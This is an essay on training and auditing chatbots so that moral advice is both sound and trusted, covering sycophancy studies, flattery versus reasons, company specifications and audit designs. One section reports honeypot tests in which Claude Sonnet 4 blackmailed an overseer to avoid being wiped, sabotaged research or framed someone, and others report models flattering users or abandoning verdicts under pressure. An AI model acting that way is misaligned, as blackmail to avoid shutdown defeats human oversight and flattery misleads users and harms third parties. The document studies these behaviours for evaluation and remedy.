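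In everyday use, the rater is often the person whose conduct is in question. Wen and colleagues paid their evaluators $3 for a correct judgement on a reading question and $1.50 for a wrong one, so a model had to mislead people who wanted to be right. The user who told the secret, however, may want to hear that she did nothing wrong, and a chatbot needs little skill to persuade her of that. Giving her more time or a second opinion may not make her judgement more accurate. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a critic was useful only if the judge checked its claims, and a user who hopes to be cleared has a reason not to check them.

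The experiments on political persuasion may make this conflict look easier to resolve than it is in moral advice. In political persuasion, false claims seem to have been a by-product, so a developer could probably remove many of them without making the chatbot much less convincing. In advice about a user's own conduct, the unsound part may be what the user likes. People who heard that they were in the right trusted the adviser more, and correcting the verdict would remove the reason for that extra trust.

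### Persuading by reasons, flattery or pressure

A factual assistant can succeed by giving the right answer, whatever the user does with it, but a moral adviser is often meant to change what someone does. If the user should apologise, even sound advice has partly failed if it doesn't persuade her to. Persuasion is therefore part of what a moral adviser has to do, so the objection to training for it has to be about how the adviser persuades.

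One way to judge a method of persuasion is to ask whether it would work just as well for the opposite advice. The examples below are invented.

| Means | Used to recommend an apology | Used to recommend against one |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | "She told you in private, and you told three people without asking her." | "She had asked you to tell them if you were ever worried." |
| Flattery | "You're too good a friend not to put this right." | "You're too good a friend to have anything to apologise for." |
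| Pressure | "Anyone decent would have apologised by now." | "Anyone with self-respect would wait for her to call." |

The reasons depend on what happened, and the user can reject them if they are false. The flattery and the pressure can support either conclusion equally well because they don't rely on facts.

An adviser can give reasons and still persuade unfairly. For example, the trained reading model made up evidence, and the most persuasive political chatbots made far more claims than most people would check. Fair persuasion therefore requires reasons that are true and few enough for the listener to assess. The adviser also shouldn't leave out important reasons on the other side.

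Emotion can be part of fair persuasion. If a user has told others about a friend's diagnosis, hearing that people often feel exposed when this happens may upset her, but it also explains why telling others was wrong. An adviser that never mentioned feelings would leave out much of what matters in a quarrel. Appealing to emotion becomes pressure when the adviser makes her feel worse than the facts justify, for example by suggesting without evidence that she has set back her friend's recovery.

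Another common test of fair persuasion is whether the method would still work if the person knew about it. The chatbot that shifted people's moral judgements without their realising it looks bad by this standard, although nobody tested whether telling them would have made a difference. A method can also pass this test and still be unfair. Flattery can work even on people who expect it, as the experiment with warning banners suggests, but it doesn't give them a good reason to change their minds.

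If training rewards flattery because it produces apologies, the model may also flatter people into apologising when they have done nothing wrong. Someone who judges advice by its effects might accept flattery if it leads the user to apologise and the friend is better off. That may be right in a single conversation, but developers train a model on many. Flattery also prepares the user poorly for the apology, because the friend may ask what it is for, and a user who has only heard that she is a good friend may not know.

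## Training for sound moral advice that people will still accept

The best reason to care about trust is that advice does no good if people ignore it. If the user who told her friend's secret closes the app as soon as a chatbot criticises her, the friend gets no apology, even if the criticism was accurate. The user may also take her next quarrel to a chatbot that always agrees with her. Developers therefore have a moral reason, as well as a commercial one, to care whether people accept the advice.

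### Uptake multiplied by quality

One simple way to weigh acceptance against soundness is to multiply uptake by quality. Uptake is the chance that the user acts on the advice. Quality is how much good the advice does if she acts on it, where 1 means fully sound and a negative number means harmful. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Reply | Uptake | Quality | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
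| Blunt and sound | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Tactful and sound | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Flattering and wrong | 0.8 | -0.5 | -0.40 |
| Softened and partly sound | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

Tact alone removes some of the conflict between trust and soundness. The tactful reply gives the same advice as the blunt one but does two thirds more good because more people follow it. Trust has no value of its own here, since the flattering reply gives bad advice and does more harm when more people follow it.

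The conflict remains in the last row. The softened reply might tell the user that she "could perhaps have checked first" and suggest a friendly message, without mentioning that she broke a confidence or owes an apology. This is worse advice than the tactful reply, yet its expected benefit is slightly higher. At an uptake of 0.8, the softened reply has the higher expected benefit as long as its quality stays above 0.625.

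Small changes to the numbers would reverse that result. For example, the tactful reply would come out ahead if better wording raised its uptake from 0.5 to 0.57. Frank advice may also do better than it does in the table, since most people who read a disapproving reply in Cheng and colleagues' experiments apologised or admitted fault, although they did so in a message that nobody would receive. The model also assumes that people follow softened advice as a whole, but a user might accept the reassurance, which is the worst part of the advice, and never send the friendly message.

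### Why the sum should not settle the matter

Even if the numbers were accurate, honesty would be a reason to reject the softened reply. The user asked whether she had done anything wrong, and the reply is so often accepted because it leaves her with a mistaken idea of the answer. She would probably object if she learned why the chatbot had worded it that way.

The sum also treats the user's acceptance as something to increase, but accepting or rejecting advice is her decision. She may have a good reason to reject it, perhaps one she hasn't mentioned. She can weigh the chatbot's verdict and reasons against what she knows, but if the chatbot gives her whichever version she is most likely to accept, it has made part of the decision for her.

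Much of the harm from softened advice falls on the friend, who has no say in it. A measure of quality can in principle include that harm, but averaging can still hide it. An adviser could score well by helping many users a little while harming a few people those users had wronged.

Honest advice can still be gentle. A doctor may break bad news gradually, and a chatbot may leave out minor criticisms that would distract from the main one. If someone is in danger, getting them to accept some help may matter more than giving a complete answer. For ordinary quarrels, though, developers should use the likelihood that a person will accept an answer only to choose among honest answers.

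### Scoring content and tone separately

A single rating of a reply combines judgments of its advice and its wording, so developers could collect two scores instead. People who know the facts would check the content against written criteria, such as whether the reply answers the question, invents nothing about the people involved and suggests a way to put things right. Users would rate only the tone. If a reply scored low, developers would then know whether to change the advice or the wording.

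Scoring content and tone separately loses much of its benefit if developers then add the two scores together. Suppose the tactful reply gets 9 out of 10 for content and 5 for tone, while the softened one gets 6 and 9. The softened reply wins 15 to 14 because its tone makes up for what it leaves out. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update describes a similar weakness, in which other changes weakened the signal that had been restraining sycophancy.

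Raters may also struggle to judge content separately from tone, as in Meincke and colleagues' study. Changing the wording can also change the advice. For example, "you should apologise" and "you might think about getting in touch" differ in both tone and what they recommend.

### Fixing the content and tuning the tone

A stricter method is to discard every reply that fails the content criteria, then use people's ratings to choose among the rest. In the invented example, the developer would discard the flattering and softened replies, and users would then prefer the tactful reply to the blunt one. In reinforcement learning, the developer could give every failing reply the lowest possible reward, so that a charming tone could never make up for a wrong verdict.

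Earlier experiments suggest that developers have considerable freedom to make moral advice both sound and acceptable. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm style did not significantly change the harm done by affirming replies, and girls considered a female robot most credible when it calmly contradicted a sexist remark.

But training a model to change its tone can accidentally change the content of its answers. The models that Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained to sound warmer made more factual errors, even though the training examples were supposed to keep their original meaning. Developers therefore need to check what the trained model writes as well as the training examples.

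It can also be hard to tell which changes affect only the tone. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 in response to user feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow. One aim was to reduce unnecessary caveats. Many caveats should be cut, but "I've only heard your side" is often part of sound advice about a quarrel.

Strong optimisation may also produce replies that only technically pass the content check, for example by mentioning the broken confidence in half a sentence after a paragraph of praise. To prevent this, the criteria would have to include whether an ordinary reader understands the verdict after reading the reply.

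### Better-placed raters and later outcomes

Both methods need someone to judge the content, and the person whose conduct is in question is a poor choice. Developers can instead show both sides of the quarrel to raters who have no stake in it. Chatbot Arena voters strongly prefer responses that validate invalid moral claims, which is weak evidence that disinterested raters would do better.

Disinterested raters don't have to live with the advice, so they may be too ready to condemn a stranger. They also can't tell a developer whether a particular criticism would make the user close the app. It therefore makes sense to ask these raters to judge the advice's content and users to judge its tone. Developers rarely have the other person's account of a real quarrel, so they would mostly have to show the raters invented cases.

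Another option is to ask users later whether the advice helped, when they know more about how things turned out. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on OpenAI contrasts asking whether a reply helps the customer with asking whether it immediately pleases them. A user who apologised to someone may be able to judge whether the reply helped her much better a month later than at the time.

Outcomes are noisy, however. If sound advice raised the share of friendships that survive a quarrel from 40% to 45%, a company would need about 1,500 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. A large company could compare two versions of a chatbot this way, but the outcome of a single conversation would be very weak evidence of whether the chatbot's advice was sound.

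A later rating can also be as biased as an immediate one. A user who never apologised may report a month later that she is better off without the friend, and developers don't hear the friend's side. If developers instead rewarded reconciliation, the model might learn to push people back towards partners they had good reason to leave.

Researchers at Georgetown Law have published a list of ways to reduce the risks of sycophancy, but they think companies are unlikely to adopt these measures voluntarily because the measures may conflict with how companies make money. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people were more inclined to return to the adviser that affirmed them, so a company that corrected its users more often might lose some of them.

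### Training on principles and reasons

Developers can also train a model on explanations of why some actions are better than others, hoping it will then handle situations nobody has rated. Anthropic's researchers tested this approach, but they studied how an AI behaves when it is itself tempted, not how well it advises people.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) used fictional tests called honeypots, in which an AI agent can reach its goal by doing something wrong. In one, an agent about to be wiped has read emails revealing that the man in charge is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. The others offered chances to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of the tests on average. The researchers trained it further on various sets of examples.

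| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Examples similar to the tests, in which the AI does nothing wrong (about 30 million tokens) | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples (about 85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewriting step | 19% |

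The AI behaved well in all the training examples that resembled the tests, but the misbehaviour rate was much lower after training on examples in which it also explained its reasons. To produce those examples, the researchers added an instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and oppose deception, then removed it before training. This is fairly good evidence that including reasons helps, although the instruction may also have changed the replies in other ways.

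The advice examples worked with much less text, even though they were less like the tests. In each example, a user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI helped the user think it through. Claude drafted each reply, then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic explains how it wants Claude to behave and why. The rewriting was the most important step. But it may have improved the replies' verdicts and thoroughness as well as their reasons, so the experiment can't show which mattered most.

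The researchers also tried selecting examples with the preference model they used for RLHF. This worked even worse than using an AI judge to check whether the AI had behaved well. They attribute the result to the preference model being poorly calibrated for such situations. The preferences it had learned were a poor guide to ethical behaviour in this case, though they came mostly from ordinary chat.

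Training on the advice examples also gave the best results on a broader automated check for misaligned behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But models trained this way gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so they had not fully adopted the principles they could describe.

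Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only some kinds of wrongdoing, that they experimented mostly on small and medium-sized models, and that other companies may get different results. They did not measure whether the trained models gave users sounder advice or whether users accepted it, which is the larger gap for moral advice. A model that refuses to blackmail anyone might still tell the user that she was a good friend. Because Claude wrote and revised the examples, the training could also have reinforced any mistakes in the constitution or in Claude's interpretation of it.

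### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describe how each company wants its models to behave, and they largely agree on flattery and honesty. OpenAI wants its assistant to be a "firm sounding board" and not to change its stance just to agree with the user. Anthropic tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage reliance that isn't in their interest. Both companies forbid even the white lies that many people consider polite.

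In an OpenAI example similar to the case of the broken confidence, a user has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive him. OpenAI counts "I'm sure she'll forgive you if you're truly sorry" as a violation because the assistant can't know that. By the same standard, the comforting reply should not have guessed why the friend was silent. OpenAI also considers it a form of lying to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding. This standard would rule out many softened replies.

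OpenAI and Anthropic both discourage lecturing. OpenAI objects to a refusal that begins "I can't in good conscience condone racism", but accepts one in which the model declines to write jokes that insult people because of their race. The accepted version still gives a moral reason, without implying that the user needs a lesson. Anthropic tells Claude not to moralise when nobody has asked for ethical guidance. Under both rules, a model can still answer "Did I do anything wrong?", because the user has asked for a moral judgement.

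OpenAI and Anthropic both prefer restraint on contested questions. OpenAI wants its assistant to generally describe the laws, norms and perspectives on a question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a side. It still wants the assistant to clearly condemn slavery and genocide. Anthropic wants Claude to be as reticent as a professional about its own opinions on divisive political issues.

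Neither approach fits a private quarrel well. When a user asks whether to leave a boyfriend, OpenAI wants the assistant to reply that only the user can decide. That reply is sensible for a decision about the future, but it would be evasive if the user asked whether she had wronged a friend. A model could also stay neutral to avoid giving unwelcome verdicts, and Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval.

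The companies differ more in how firmly they apply their rules. OpenAI ranks its rules by who can override them. Nobody can override its fairness rule, which requires the same standards for similar cases. But a company that builds an app on OpenAI's models can explicitly override the rules against flattery and lying, subject to OpenAI's usage policies, so an app could in principle tell the model to take the user's side. Anthropic relies more on Claude's judgement than on ranked rules, but treats honesty as very nearly an absolute requirement.

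OpenAI has revised its document several times, and the August 2026 revision clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters when a user's account of a quarrel includes guesses about other people's motives. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the document, and Anthropic warns in the version of its constitution online in late November 2026 that Claude may not always live up to the constitution's ideals. The documents are good evidence of what the companies intend, but testing is needed to find out how the models behave.

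### When resistance to flattery goes too far

Training a model not to give in to users may also make it ignore evidence they offer. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on factual and mathematical questions. After the model answered, the researchers either suggested a wrong answer and asked whether it was sure, or gave it a note with relevant evidence. A good model should keep a correct answer when pressed without evidence and correct a wrong one when given evidence.

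The researchers then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. Three of the four gave in less often on all four sets of questions. But on three of the four sets, all three of these models corrected their own mistakes less often when given evidence in at least one of two forms, though some of the drops were small. In the worst case, a model gave in 33 percentage points less often but corrected its own mistakes about 50 points less often. The fourth model gave in more often after training.

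Training for both goals at once worked better. It improved both in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. The parts of each network most involved in the two behaviours overlapped heavily, which may be why it is hard to change one without the other.

The problem could be worse in moral advice, where most of the evidence comes from the user. Even before the extra training, models corrected themselves 7 to 15 points less often when the researchers presented the note as the user's own claim. Suppose the user responds to criticism by adding, "She had asked me to tell them if I was ever worried." This new fact should probably change the verdict, but a chatbot trained to stand firm might treat it as more pressure.

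Ma and colleagues used only evidence that supported the correct answer, but the user might be inventing an excuse. A chatbot can deal with this by saying that telling the others was reasonable if the friend did ask for that. It should not change its answer if the user only repeats that she meant well.

The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that disagreement can also be a form of flattery. Someone who takes pride in handling criticism may enjoy getting some from a chatbot. A developer who measured progress by how often the chatbot disagreed would mistake such flattery for honesty, and might also train it to find fault with people who did nothing wrong.

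### Whose idea of correctness

Most of these remedies require someone to decide what sound advice is. A critic can fairly object that a few companies would then impose their moral views on hundreds of millions of people. A chatbot can spread a bias more widely than a human adviser because it can give the same slant to everyone who asks.

This objection has reached the press. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), an article in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, is about the ethicists who shape Claude's values. The objection doesn't depend on whether morality is objective. Even if it is, a company can be wrong about it, and its users did not choose the people who write its rules.

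Publishing an AI's rules helps only if people can understand them. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution mainly for Claude. Yuval Shany argues, in a passage quoted in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, that Anthropic should have produced a more accessible version if it believed the public could not easily read the original. In its summary of the constitution, Anthropic writes that it wants Claude to handle moral uncertainty and disagreement with nuance. This may make Claude less dogmatic, although Anthropic still decides what counts as nuance.

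Approval ratings aren't neutral either, because the person rating the advice is often a party to the quarrel. A developer who relies on them to avoid setting a moral standard still sets one that favours the user over the friend they are quarrelling with.

Developers can reduce the problem by requiring a chatbot only to invent no facts, treat both sides alike and mention the people affected, without requiring a particular verdict on every quarrel. Some cases would still be hard, because families differ, for example, on whether telling relatives about an illness is a duty or a betrayal. A chatbot could ask what the friend would have expected and explain how the answer affects its verdict.

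A modest standard is harder to find for religious questions. Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes Anthropic's finding that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality, a higher rate than for relationships. Some of these replies may have encouraged dangerous delusions. The automated judge may have labelled others sycophantic simply because it was more sceptical than the user about whether a dream could carry a message.

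Developers can also ask the public to help write the rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as part of an effort to build AI that more people can understand and help shape. OpenAI had already used public input in its September 2025 revision of the Spec. Public input is also a form of approval, and a majority can support a bad rule. But people who judge a rule in advance don't know which side of a future quarrel they will be on. Before any of this happened, the user might well have agreed that a chatbot should tell people when they have broken a confidence.

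## How to audit moral advice for the gap between trust and correctness

A developer can write sensible principles, train a chatbot on them carefully and still release one that tells both people in a quarrel that they did nothing wrong. Someone has to test the finished chatbot to find out whether it does this. A small team could run most of these tests with a few hundred stories and ordinary access to the chatbot.

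| Test | Input | What to count | How it can mislead | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | Two accounts of one conflict | Conflicts in which the chatbot clears both narrators | The accounts differ in their facts | In use |
| Identity swap, speaker | One rebuke from a male or a female persona | Differences in people's ratings | Too few raters | In use, in small studies |
| Identity swap, user | One story with the user's gender changed | Changes in verdict or wording, by direction | Random variation between answers | In use |
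| Pressure | An objection that gives no reasons | Verdicts that flip | The chatbot stops giving verdicts | In use |
| Trust against correctness | Pairs of replies that experts have ranked | Pairs in which people trust the worse reply more | Experts make mistakes too | Proposal |
| Follow-up | Users randomly given different versions | Later conduct and regret | People drop out | Mostly a proposal |

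Both-sides tests and identity swaps are swap tests, which change one morally irrelevant detail and check whether the answer changes.

### Telling both sides of a quarrel

For a both-sides test, the auditor lists the facts that both people would accept, then writes a first-person account from each person's point of view. In the broken-confidence case, both accounts would include that the friend spoke in private, that the user told three people, and that she was worried. The auditor gives each account to the chatbot in a new conversation, with its memory switched off, and asks whether the narrator did anything wrong.

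Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a large version of this test in *ELEPHANT*. They took 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole in which voters had judged the writer not at fault, and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other person's point of view. Eleven models then judged the narrator of each version "at fault" or "not at fault". On average, the models found both narrators not at fault in 48% of the conflicts. The rate was 15% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o, and 49% to 68% for the seven models with downloadable weights.

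These verdicts probably understate how often models side with both narrators in longer answers. When the models could answer freely, they accepted both narrators' framing of events in 76% of the conflicts. GPT-5 did so in 81%, although it had explicitly cleared both in only 22%. An auditor should therefore test full replies as well as verdicts.

The 48% average may reflect leniency towards everyone instead of favouritism towards the user, because a model that ignored every story and cleared 70% of narrators at random would clear both sides in 49% of conflicts. Cheng and colleagues also rewrote the stories in the third person, so that the narrator no longer appeared to be the user. The rate fell only from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 68% to 64% for Llama-8B, and it rose by one percentage point for Llama-70B. If the models had mainly been siding with the user, the rate should have fallen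 much further. General leniency, or the slant of a story told from one side, probably explains much of the score. The user gets a bad verdict either way, but a developer needs to know the cause to fix the problem.

Automatic rewriting can also change the facts. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026) found that 52% of the flipped posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points. This was a five-week student project, but the check is easy to repeat. Anyone running the test should have a person compare the two accounts before using them.

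The score also doesn't penalize a chatbot for blaming people too readily. A chatbot that blamed every narrator would get a perfect 0%, though it would be no more useful than one that cleared them all. Auditors should report how often the chatbot clears both people, blames both, clears only the person the voters cleared, and clears only the other one. They should also allow answers such as "neither of you" and "both of you", since some quarrels have no single culprit.

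Finally, the auditor should test the product that people use. Klem and Peters found that ChatGPT cleared both narrators 24.2 percentage points more often in the consumer app than through the programming interface. They submitted each story to the apps three times, and in 91.4% of cases the chatbot's pair of verdicts led to the same result all three times. Repeating the test takes little effort and shows how much of a difference between two chatbots could be due to chance.

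### Changing who speaks and who asks

An identity swap can test either the people who rate rebukes or the chatbot that writes advice. To test raters, the auditor keeps the words of a rebuke fixed, varies the gender of the speaker and of the person rebuked, and recruits enough men and women to compare their ratings. The 2020 study of the robots Bob and Alice used this design, but with only 118 people.

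An audit needs a large sample to detect small differences in how wording affects each persona's ratings. In the invented ratings from the earlier example, strong wording lowered Alice's likability by 0.2 points and raised Bob's by 0.2. If each person rates one reply and ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, an auditor would need about 200 people for each combination of persona and wording, or 800 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that pattern. Testing for it separately among men and women would take 800 of each.

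To test the chatbot, the auditor changes the user's stated gender and compares the answers. Si and colleagues had models write scenarios with placeholders for the two people, had other models check the drafts for hints of gender, and only then added "I am a man" or "I am a woman." They also scored wording, which matters because two replies can reach the same verdict in very different language. In conflicts between couples, men received an average of 3.3 more punitive words per reply than women.

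Chatbots can give different answers to the same question, so auditors should record the direction of changes in verdicts as well as their number. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, changing one person's gender in a story altered 10.7% of GPT-5 mini's verdicts. But when they gave the model the same version of a story five times, only 90% to 93% of its verdicts matched the majority. This implies that two identical questions would get different verdicts roughly a tenth of the time, so much of the 10.7% could be noise.

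However, noise should favour men about as often as women. Of GPT-5 mini's changed verdicts, 3,502 favoured women and 1,326 favoured men. The difference, 4.8% of all comparisons, is a much better measure of bias than the total. The researchers used McNemar's test, which checks whether such an imbalance is too large to be due to chance.

Some swaps also fail. When people checked 50 of the rewritten posts, the narrator's intended gender was clear in 92%. Failed swaps make a bias look smaller than it is. A swap that makes a story implausible can also create a difference unrelated to gender.

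Human judges provide a useful comparison. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2024) matched similar stories on r/AmITheAsshole whose main characters differed in gender. Gender had no direct effect on the voters' judgements, except in stories about friendship and relationships, where men were judged more harshly. A chatbot that also judges men more harshly in these stories may have learned to do so from people, but that doesn't justify treating similar cases differently.

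### Objecting without giving a reason

In a pressure test, the auditor asks for a verdict, objects without offering new facts, and sees whether the verdict changes. For example, after the chatbot tells the user that she broke a confidence, the auditor might reply, "No, you're wrong. Think again."

Rabby, Papon and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Sycophancy in Vision Language Models*, ran this test on 13 models that can interpret pictures. They showed each model a picture and asked it to choose between "morally wrong" and "not morally wrong". They then disagreed with the answer and asked again. On their larger set of 1,264 pictures, the share of answers that changed ranged from 2.5% for GPT-4o to 65.6% for InternVL3.5-38B.

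GPT-4o's low flip rate understates how often the objection changed its answers. The researchers counted a flip only when a model moved from one definite verdict to the other, but the share of pictures on which GPT-4o gave no definite verdict rose from 22% to 45% after the objection. Auditors should separately count changes from a definite verdict to an evasive answer, because a chatbot that drops a sound verdict has still changed its answer in response to pressure.

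A model that changes its answer after an objection isn't necessarily deferring to the user. Qwen2-VL-2B called 51% of the pictures morally wrong at first and 99.9% after the researchers objected to its answers. It changed its answer when they objected to "not morally wrong" but almost never when they objected to "morally wrong". That looks more like a default answer than deference.

Rabby and colleagues also compared the models' answers before and after the objection with the pictures' accepted labels. This separates abandoned correct answers from corrected mistakes, which a single flip rate would combine. InternVL3.5-38B abandoned 61% of its correct answers and corrected 72% of its wrong ones, so it changed most answers whether or not they were right. GPT-4o abandoned few correct answers for the opposite verdict, but it also corrected hardly any mistakes.

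The tone of the objection made a great difference:

| Model | Verdicts flipped after strong disagreement | Verdicts flipped after a milder suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B | 40.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 23.1% | 1.5% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 6.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers tried the suggestion on only 130 pictures, compared with 1,264 for the strong disagreement. A model that flips on none of 130 pictures may still flip occasionally, but its true rate is probably below about 3%. The smaller sample therefore can't explain the difference for LLaVA. An audit that used only mild objections could have passed a model that gave in to firm ones 41% of the time. Real users object in many ways, so auditors should test several tones and report the results for each separately.

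Pressure also affects text models unevenly. *The Moral Cost of Agreement* tested whether models' moral ratings move towards ratings the user has stated, and reports that strongly positive inducements had weak or even negative effects. An auditor who pushed in only one direction could miss the problem or exaggerate it.

Pressure tests also need a control. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, point out that asking "Are you sure?" doesn't distinguish sycophancy from a general lack of robustness. The auditor could repeat the question neutrally to one copy of the chatbot, object to a second copy's answer without giving reasons, and tell a third a relevant new fact, such as that the friend had asked the user to tell the others. Usually, only the new fact should make the chatbot reconsider. An audit that left out the new fact would reward the stubbornness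 that Ma and colleagues found in models trained to resist pressure.

The same problem affects one of the remedies that Rabby and colleagues tested. When a user disagreed, their system discarded the conversation, showed the model five slightly different views of the picture, and took a majority vote. This reduced InternVL3.5-38B's flip rate from 65.6% to 7.0%. The method suits a picture that contains all the evidence, but in a quarrel, discarding the user's objection could also discard the fact that should change the verdict.

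### Counting when people trust the worse reply

Swap tests and pressure tests can reveal unsound advice, but they don't measure whether people trust it. A direct measure of the gap would compare trust with correctness on the same replies. This test is a proposal, and it would work as follows:

1. Collect pairs of replies to the same message, from many different conflicts.
2. Give a panel of experts both sides of each conflict. Without knowing who or what wrote the replies, they decide which gives sounder advice by a published standard.
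3. Set aside the pairs that the panel can't rank, and report how many there were.
4. Ask other people to imagine being the user and choose the reply they trust more, without telling them the panel's ranking.
5. Count the pairs in which most of them trust the worse reply more.

Suppose the panel can rank 200 pairs, and people trust the worse reply more in 70 of them. The score is 70/200, or 35%. Its standard error is the square root of 0.35 × 0.65 / 200, or about 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of about 28% to 42%. A developer who chose between such replies by trust alone would pick the worse one about a third of the time. At a score of 50%, trust would identify the better reply no more often than a coin toss, and at higher scores it would do so less often.

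The interval assumes that the pairs are independent. If the auditor had written five pairs for each of 40 conflicts, people's reactions to pairs from the same conflict would probably be similar. With a correlation of 0.3 between such pairs, the interval would widen to about 25% to 45%. Using 200 different conflicts is better.

The total also doesn't explain why people trusted the worse replies. Suppose the worse reply was the more affirming one in 100 of the pairs and the more critical one in the other 100. The same 70 mistakes could be split in very different ways:

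| Invented result | Worse reply more affirming | Worse reply more critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters make mistakes in both directions | 35 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 70 of 200 |
| Raters are drawn to affirmation | 55 of 100 | 15 of 100 | 70 of 200 |

In the upper row, trust is an unreliable guide but isn't biased towards flattery. In the lower row, tuning for trust would make the chatbot more affirming even when affirmation was wrong. The auditor should plan this comparison in advance and include enough pairs of both kinds. The auditor could identify other causes in the same way, by comparing longer replies with shorter ones, or warmer replies with cooler ones.

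Researchers have used parts of this method. Cheng and colleagues found that, in existing preference datasets, preferred replies to advice queries offered emotional validation slightly more often than rejected ones (38% versus 33%), but nobody had judged which reply gave the better advice. Meincke and colleagues asked both laypeople and a panel which advice was more useful, but didn't first have the panel establish which was sounder.

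### Asking what happened later

The most important outcomes come after the conversation, such as whether the user apologises. The *Science* experiments by Cheng and colleagues measured only intentions, and the three-week study by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues didn't measure whether people had put right a particular wrong.

In a follow-up audit, auditors would randomly assign consenting users to one of two versions of a chatbot, then ask them a few weeks later what they did, whether they regret it, and whether they would want the same advice again. The questions should cover both kinds of regret, since some people will wish they had apologised and others will wish they hadn't. Before the audit starts, independent raters should judge which users seem to owe an apology, because otherwise a chatbot could score well by persuading everyone to apologise.

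People who disliked the advice may not answer the follow-up, and this can reverse the result. Suppose 1,000 people use a frank chatbot and 300 answer, of whom 180 (60%) apologised. Another 1,000 use an affirming chatbot and 500 answer, of whom 250 (50%) apologised. The frank chatbot looks better among those who answered, but if nobody else apologised, the rates among all users are 18% for the frank chatbot and 25% for the affirming one. The auditor should report both calculations and try to keep the response rates similar.

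The other person in the quarrel could say whether the user apologized and whether it helped, but contacting her raises a serious privacy problem. In the case of the broken confidence, contacting the friend would reveal that the user had also discussed her illness with a chatbot. A safer study would recruit pairs who both agree to take part, though such pairs probably get on better than most people who are quarrelling.

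### When the judges are wrong

Experts sometimes prefer the wrong reply, which distorts the trust score. If the panel picked the wrong reply in 10% of pairs, and its mistakes were unrelated to which replies laypeople trusted, a true score of about 31% would appear as 35%. If experts and laypeople were both impressed by the same polished but unsound replies, the score would instead appear too low. Having separate panels rank the same pairs would show how often experts disagree, but it wouldn't reveal a bias they all share.

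AI judges are much cheaper and have the same problem. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether longer replies were sycophantic, and it matched the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time on each measure. That is accurate enough to detect large differences but not to measure them precisely. If a judge is right 83% of the time whatever the correct answer is, a true rate of 20% will appear as about 30% and a true rate of 60% as about 57%, so a real gap of 40 points between two chatbots would shrink to about 26.

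Errors that depend on the subject, such as an AI judge's own bias against men, are more serious than random errors. Auditors can reduce this risk by replacing "girlfriend" and "boyfriend" with "partner" in the replies before the judge sees them. They should also have people check a sample for each chatbot and each gender, because a judge can be accurate on average and still be biased against one group. Using several AI judges helps less if they all learned from similar text.

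Once a test is public, developers can train for it, deliberately or not. Cheng and colleagues trained versions of Llama-8B to be less sycophantic, and two of them scored 0% on the both-sides test. But those two gave no usable verdict on most of the stories, so their perfect scores meant little. Another version, trained to be less indirect, became about as direct as human advisers, but it cleared both sides 75% of the time, up from 68%. Auditors should report missing verdicts, use several tests, and keep some newly written conflicts secret.

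Batzner and colleagues also object to the whole approach, because none of the studies they reviewed measured how people perceived sycophancy, which they argue is behaviour aimed at winning human approval. They recommend that researchers who don't measure perception use a more modest term, such as "agreeableness bias".

Later experiments have measured users' perceptions, but those measurements can't replace the other tests. Some people mistook affirmation for impartiality, so an audit that relied on users to notice flattery would miss much of it. Still, the complaint is right that a both-sides score shows that a chatbot gave two conflicting verdicts, not that users felt flattered or trusted it more.

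### Who should run the audit

Developers can best test a chatbot before release, because they can compare unreleased versions and study real conversations. But they also want the chatbot to pass, and they may leave out the relevant test, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o update of April 2025. Outside researchers are more independent, but they usually see a chatbot only after the public does. A sensible arrangement would have developers provide early access while outsiders write the secret cases and check the scoring.

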